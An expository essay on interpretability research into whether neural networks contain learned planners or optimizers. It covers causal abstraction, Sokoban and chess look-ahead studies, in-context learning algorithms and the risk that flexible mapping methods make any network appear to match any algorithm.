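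*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example. A circuit has four binary inputs. It computes B₁, which is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and B₂, which is 1 if the last two are equal. It outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. A neural network does the same task with ordinary units. One pair of units calculates x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, replacing negative results with zero. The two units have the same value exactly when the first two inputs are equal, so checking whether the units are equal gives B₁. Another pair gives B₂ in the same way.

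To test this map, we can run the network on 0, 0, 0, 1. B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so the answer is 0. We then run it on 0, 1, 0, 0, copy the values of the first pair of units, and paste them into the first run. In the circuit, this changes B₁ to 0, which matches B₂, so the network's answer should change to 1. Researchers call such a swap an *interchange intervention*. They score a map by how often the network's answer after a swap matches the algorithm's prediction.

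### Planning in a Sokoban network

The most detailed evidence of a learned search comes from a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned from rewards alone, with no built-in planner or model of the rules. It runs its three layers three times before each move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers, on the network's activations at each square of the board. The probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. They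 did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, and together their predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. Making the agent stand still for five steps gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, and the predictions improved over those rounds. In some levels, the network first represented a short route and then replaced it with a longer one because the short one was blocked.

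To test whether the network uses these routes, the researchers built levels with a short path and a long path. They then added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short path as unused and point the way to the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 percent of cases, compared with 27.8 percent for random vectors of similar size. It pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent of cases, compared with 4.1 percent for random vectors. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2 percent compared with 31.5 percent for random vectors.

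According to Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a network of this kind represents its actions about 50 steps in advance. It also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square. Many channels stand for a direction of movement, and a high number on a square means that the box or agent will leave it in that direction. The network builds a plan as follows:

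1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short path segments next to them.
2. Other filters extend these segments square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. The same filters carry these back along the path, which erases a dead end and lets another route emerge.
4. If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the slightly stronger one wins.

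Erasing what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the fourth step by removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes stayed active.

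Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and the network fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition well in one respect, because it builds, compares and discards possible routes. Its objective is less clear. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the path channels do not represent a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that one connects to the target first. We could say that it aims for short routes, or that it aims only to get boxes onto targets and has a procedure that tends to find short routes first. Both accounts fit its normal play, just as different pairs of planner and reward can fit the same person's behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to make the network choose the longer of two routes, which favours the second account.

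### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network on positions where they could find a single best line of play. Activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually strong effect on the network's choice. Some attention heads, which move information between squares, carried it from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. The probe alone would be weak evidence, since the network could contain information about a good later move without using it to choose the next one, but the first two findings concern what the network uses.

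Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position. This paper explains less than the Sokoban work because it shows that future moves matter but does not fully explain how the network generates and compares them.

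A network can also contain a search that does not determine its output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solution the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles or works normally and is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override it. Something similar might explain why Leela can choose another move over an immediate checkmate. Two observers could agree about everything inside Leela and still disagree about whether it is an optimizer, one saying it is because it contains a search and the other saying it is not because the search does not always determine the move.

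### Which algorithm runs inside a transformer

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. In a simple version, the prompt contains pairs of numbers x and y, and the model predicts y for a new x. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that transformers trained on such tasks run gradient descent internally, with each layer taking one step to improve an implicit prediction rule. If so, they contain an optimizer whose objective is to fit the examples in the prompt.

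Whether gradient descent looks like the right description depends on the alternatives. Suppose the rule is y = wx. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)², with step size η, gives

w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ,

while the best-fitting weight is

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ².

With η = 0.2, the two formulas agree whenever the squares of the x values add up to 5, as they do for 1 and 2. For 1 and 3, the squares add up to 10, and the gradient step gives twice the best weight. A researcher who tested only prompts where the sum is 5, or who never considered the second formula, could not tell that the network was using the second formula.

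Later papers considered other algorithms and favored different ones. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) argues for a version of gradient descent that adjusts its steps to the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers implement a second-order method, "not gradient descent". Second-order methods also use the curvature of the error. Gradient descent might halve the remaining error at each step, from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.063, whereas a second-order method can roughly square it, from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.063 and 0.004. The error should therefore shrink at a different rate from layer to layer depending on which algorithm the transformer implements. For classification, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes kernel gradient descent.

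These papers do not all study the same networks, so the later ones do not simply refute the first. One step of gradient descent is provably optimal for a single layer of a simplified kind of attention. All the candidates above are optimization methods, so switching between them does not affect the claim that the network optimizes something.

A wider model family can affect it. After one gradient step from zero, the prediction for a new input x is

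η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx).

We can read this as finding a weight by gradient descent and then applying it. We can also read it as adding up the known answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one, which involves no search. The two readings describe the same multiplications in a different order. Several layers that reduce the error step by step are better evidence of an optimizer. But Taufeeque and colleagues observe that even then, fitting a regression is not agentic behaviour.

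### When any network matches any algorithm

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical system a computer. Hilary Putnam's early answer required a mapping from the system's successive states to the successive states of the computation. But a rock's physical state also changes from moment to moment, so the rock would count as playing chess if we labeled its first state as step one of a chess program, its second as step two, and so on. Geiger and colleagues recall that such triviality arguments convinced many philosophers to ask for more. David Chalmers required the system to have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. The labeled rock fails this test because the labels don't specify what would have happened if one of its states had been different.

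Interchange interventions check such causal relations, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that they cannot settle whether a network implements a particular algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Their maps convert a layer's activations into new variables, and an experimenter changes one of these variables and converts the result back. If the activations still determine the input, a complex enough map can recover the input, calculate the value the algorithm's variable should have, and store it in one of the new variables. After the experimenter changes that variable, the map can convert the result into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. Under a few further assumptions, including that the network solves the task, any algorithm for the task matches any such network. A network that looks up its moves in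 a table would then count as a planner, even though the planning is computed in the map.

Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the proposed algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. With a small neural network as the map, the algorithm matched models with random weights perfectly. It also matched models with 31 and 70 million parameters that never learn the task, though less well after training. In a simpler task about equality, the maps reached over 80 percent on a random network. One algorithm for that task stayed at about 50 percent with every map, which they attribute to the limited size of their maps.

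*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider pattern of plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that used standard statistics and found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

Geiger and colleagues' circuit shows how a map can make an unused variable appear to affect the output. A second circuit computes D₁, which is whether the first two inputs are equal, and computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four inputs. It outputs D₂, so D₁ has no effect. But if B₂ is defined as 1 when D₁ and D₂ agree and 0 otherwise, then in terms of D₁ and B₂ the second circuit becomes the first, in which both equalities help to produce the answer. D₁ appears to matter because changing it while holding B₂ fixed also changes D₂.

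### Limiting the map brings back a simplicity prior

A map that does the algorithm's work is usually longer than one that reads a variable off the activations, so the natural remedy is to limit the map's complexity. In a general form, one chooses the algorithm and the map that minimise

length of algorithm + length of map + bits needed to correct wrong predictions.

This is a simplicity prior over pairs of algorithms and maps. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, since a complex probe can learn to compute something that the network does not represent. Sutter and colleagues note that one proposal was to measure the probe's description length, but that the debate was never settled.

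The language for describing maps can now decide which algorithm wins. The figures below are invented, and both accounts make the same predictions.

| Account of the network | Algorithm | Map in language 1 | Map in language 2 | Total in 1 | Total in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1,000 bits | 6,000 bits | 500 bits | 7,000 bits | 1,500 bits |
| Rules of thumb | 4,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 5,000 bits | 5,000 bits |

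In practice, differences between languages can be much larger. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, naming one neuron takes 12 bits. Naming an arbitrary direction, which combines all the neurons in different amounts, takes about 33,000 bits at 8 bits per amount. But a language with a built-in list of 65,536 directions can name any of them in 16 bits. The invariance theorem still applies, since a longer program can contain the list, but the compiler constant could be about 2 billion bits if the list has no shorter description.

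Many researchers allow all linear maps and no others, a choice of model family that prevents the extreme cases in Sutter and colleagues' proof but not every mistake. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researcher is looking for, and finds such imitations in experiments. More flexible maps increase this risk, but a linear map can also miss a variable that the network represents nonlinearly.

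Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, doubts that directions correspond to concepts as reliably as this practice assumes. In Hewitt's experiments, adding a single direction to a language model's activations steered it towards four different tasks, depending on the strength. Adding together two directions that each steered towards one task could also produce a direction for an unrelated third task. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, so the results count against assuming linearity in general, not against every linear map.

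Penalising length works well against maps that memorise cases, because those maps grow with the number of cases. It works less well against a map that contains a general algorithm. If a planner takes 2,000 bits, a map that does the planning itself may be only about 2,000 bits longer than one that finds a planner in the network, apart from any difference in how hard the activations are to decode. Adding test cases does not widen the 2,000-bit gap, and changing the description language could eliminate it.

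### Neurons as a natural vocabulary

One way to choose a language is to use the network's own parts. Each neuron applies its activation function separately, so neurons are not interchangeable with arbitrary directions. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). So a network that used rotated neurons with the same weights would compute something else.

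Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons provide as sparse a description as *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate models that researchers train to find more useful units than neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most researchers had for years been largely wrong to think that neurons mix too many unrelated concepts to be useful units. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90 percent of these halves have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B.

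How many jobs a neuron has also depends on how we describe it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who did the work at Anthropic, describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" both in prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels and in prompts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if we describe the texts that activate it, but only one if we describe what it adds to the output. When they judged neurons by their output, Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. Cammarata likewise says that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations we include.

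Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, therefore tested whether a short description of a neuron predicts its behaviour. Another model could use such descriptions to tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage rather than in random text. They also switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in one model's expert layers, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, compared 23 models under the same limit on the loss. The share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An account of a large model can therefore involve a small share of its neurons and still be very long.

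In the Sokoban network, changing the channels for the agent's movement redirected the agent in 53.2 percent of attempts, compared with 20.7 percent using a probe. For box movements, the figures were 86.3 and 82.5 percent, respectively. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also picked up channels that correlate with the plan without affecting it.

Neurons are a better-motivated starting point than a language chosen after the fact, but examining them is not enough to determine whether a network searches. Some parts of a network have no special set of units, including the Sokoban network's encoder, which has no activation function between its layers. A claim like "this group of neurons stores a candidate route" is also about many neurons, so someone still has to choose the groups and translate them into an algorithm.

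### What interventions and new tasks add

Two descriptions of the same policy predict the same behaviour, but interventions can distinguish them if they also describe the network's internals. Suppose we repeatedly change a network's activations and record its next move. An account of the network as a planner gives each observed move probability 0.9, and a rival account gives it 0.25. Each such result favours the planner account by 1.85 bits, so 200 independent results favour it by 370 bits, enough to outweigh a prior disadvantage of 300 bits. The mapping between each account and the activations has to be fixed before the tests, because a mapping adjusted to the results could make either account fit.

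Testing on unfamiliar inputs also exposes maps that have memorised their training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map for the sentence task on names it had not seen in training, its accuracy was low. If the network itself handles new names, a correct account of it should too. However, a map that works on new inputs does not prove that the network uses the algorithm. The maps did work on new examples of a more familiar kind, and a map could also work on new inputs because it has learned the algorithm itself rather than found it in the network.

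A random network is a useful control because, if the same kind of map fits it just as well, the fit comes from the map rather than the network. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, as later researchers did with gradient descent. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) adds other precautions, such as using separate groups of low-level variables for each variable of the algorithm and changing several variables at once. It acknowledges that these do not rule out contrived maps, and it does not settle which of the valid accounts is a good explanation.

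The Sokoban account has passed unusually demanding tests. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that strengthening the filters that extend paths would stabilise longer plans, and multiplying them by 1.4 did enable the network to solve a 40-by-40 level. Bush and colleagues found that the network also adapts its plans when walls appear or disappear. We would not expect either result from a list of memorised moves. A sufficiently elaborate set of rules might explain both, but it would have to build routes, extend them and abandon blocked ones, which would make it nearly the same thing as a planner.

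For language models, the evidence is much more limited. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that some of the most extensive explanations of such models hold only for the prompts researchers tested, whereas an account based on the weights applies to every input. They consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents that appear to reason also optimize a goal internally.
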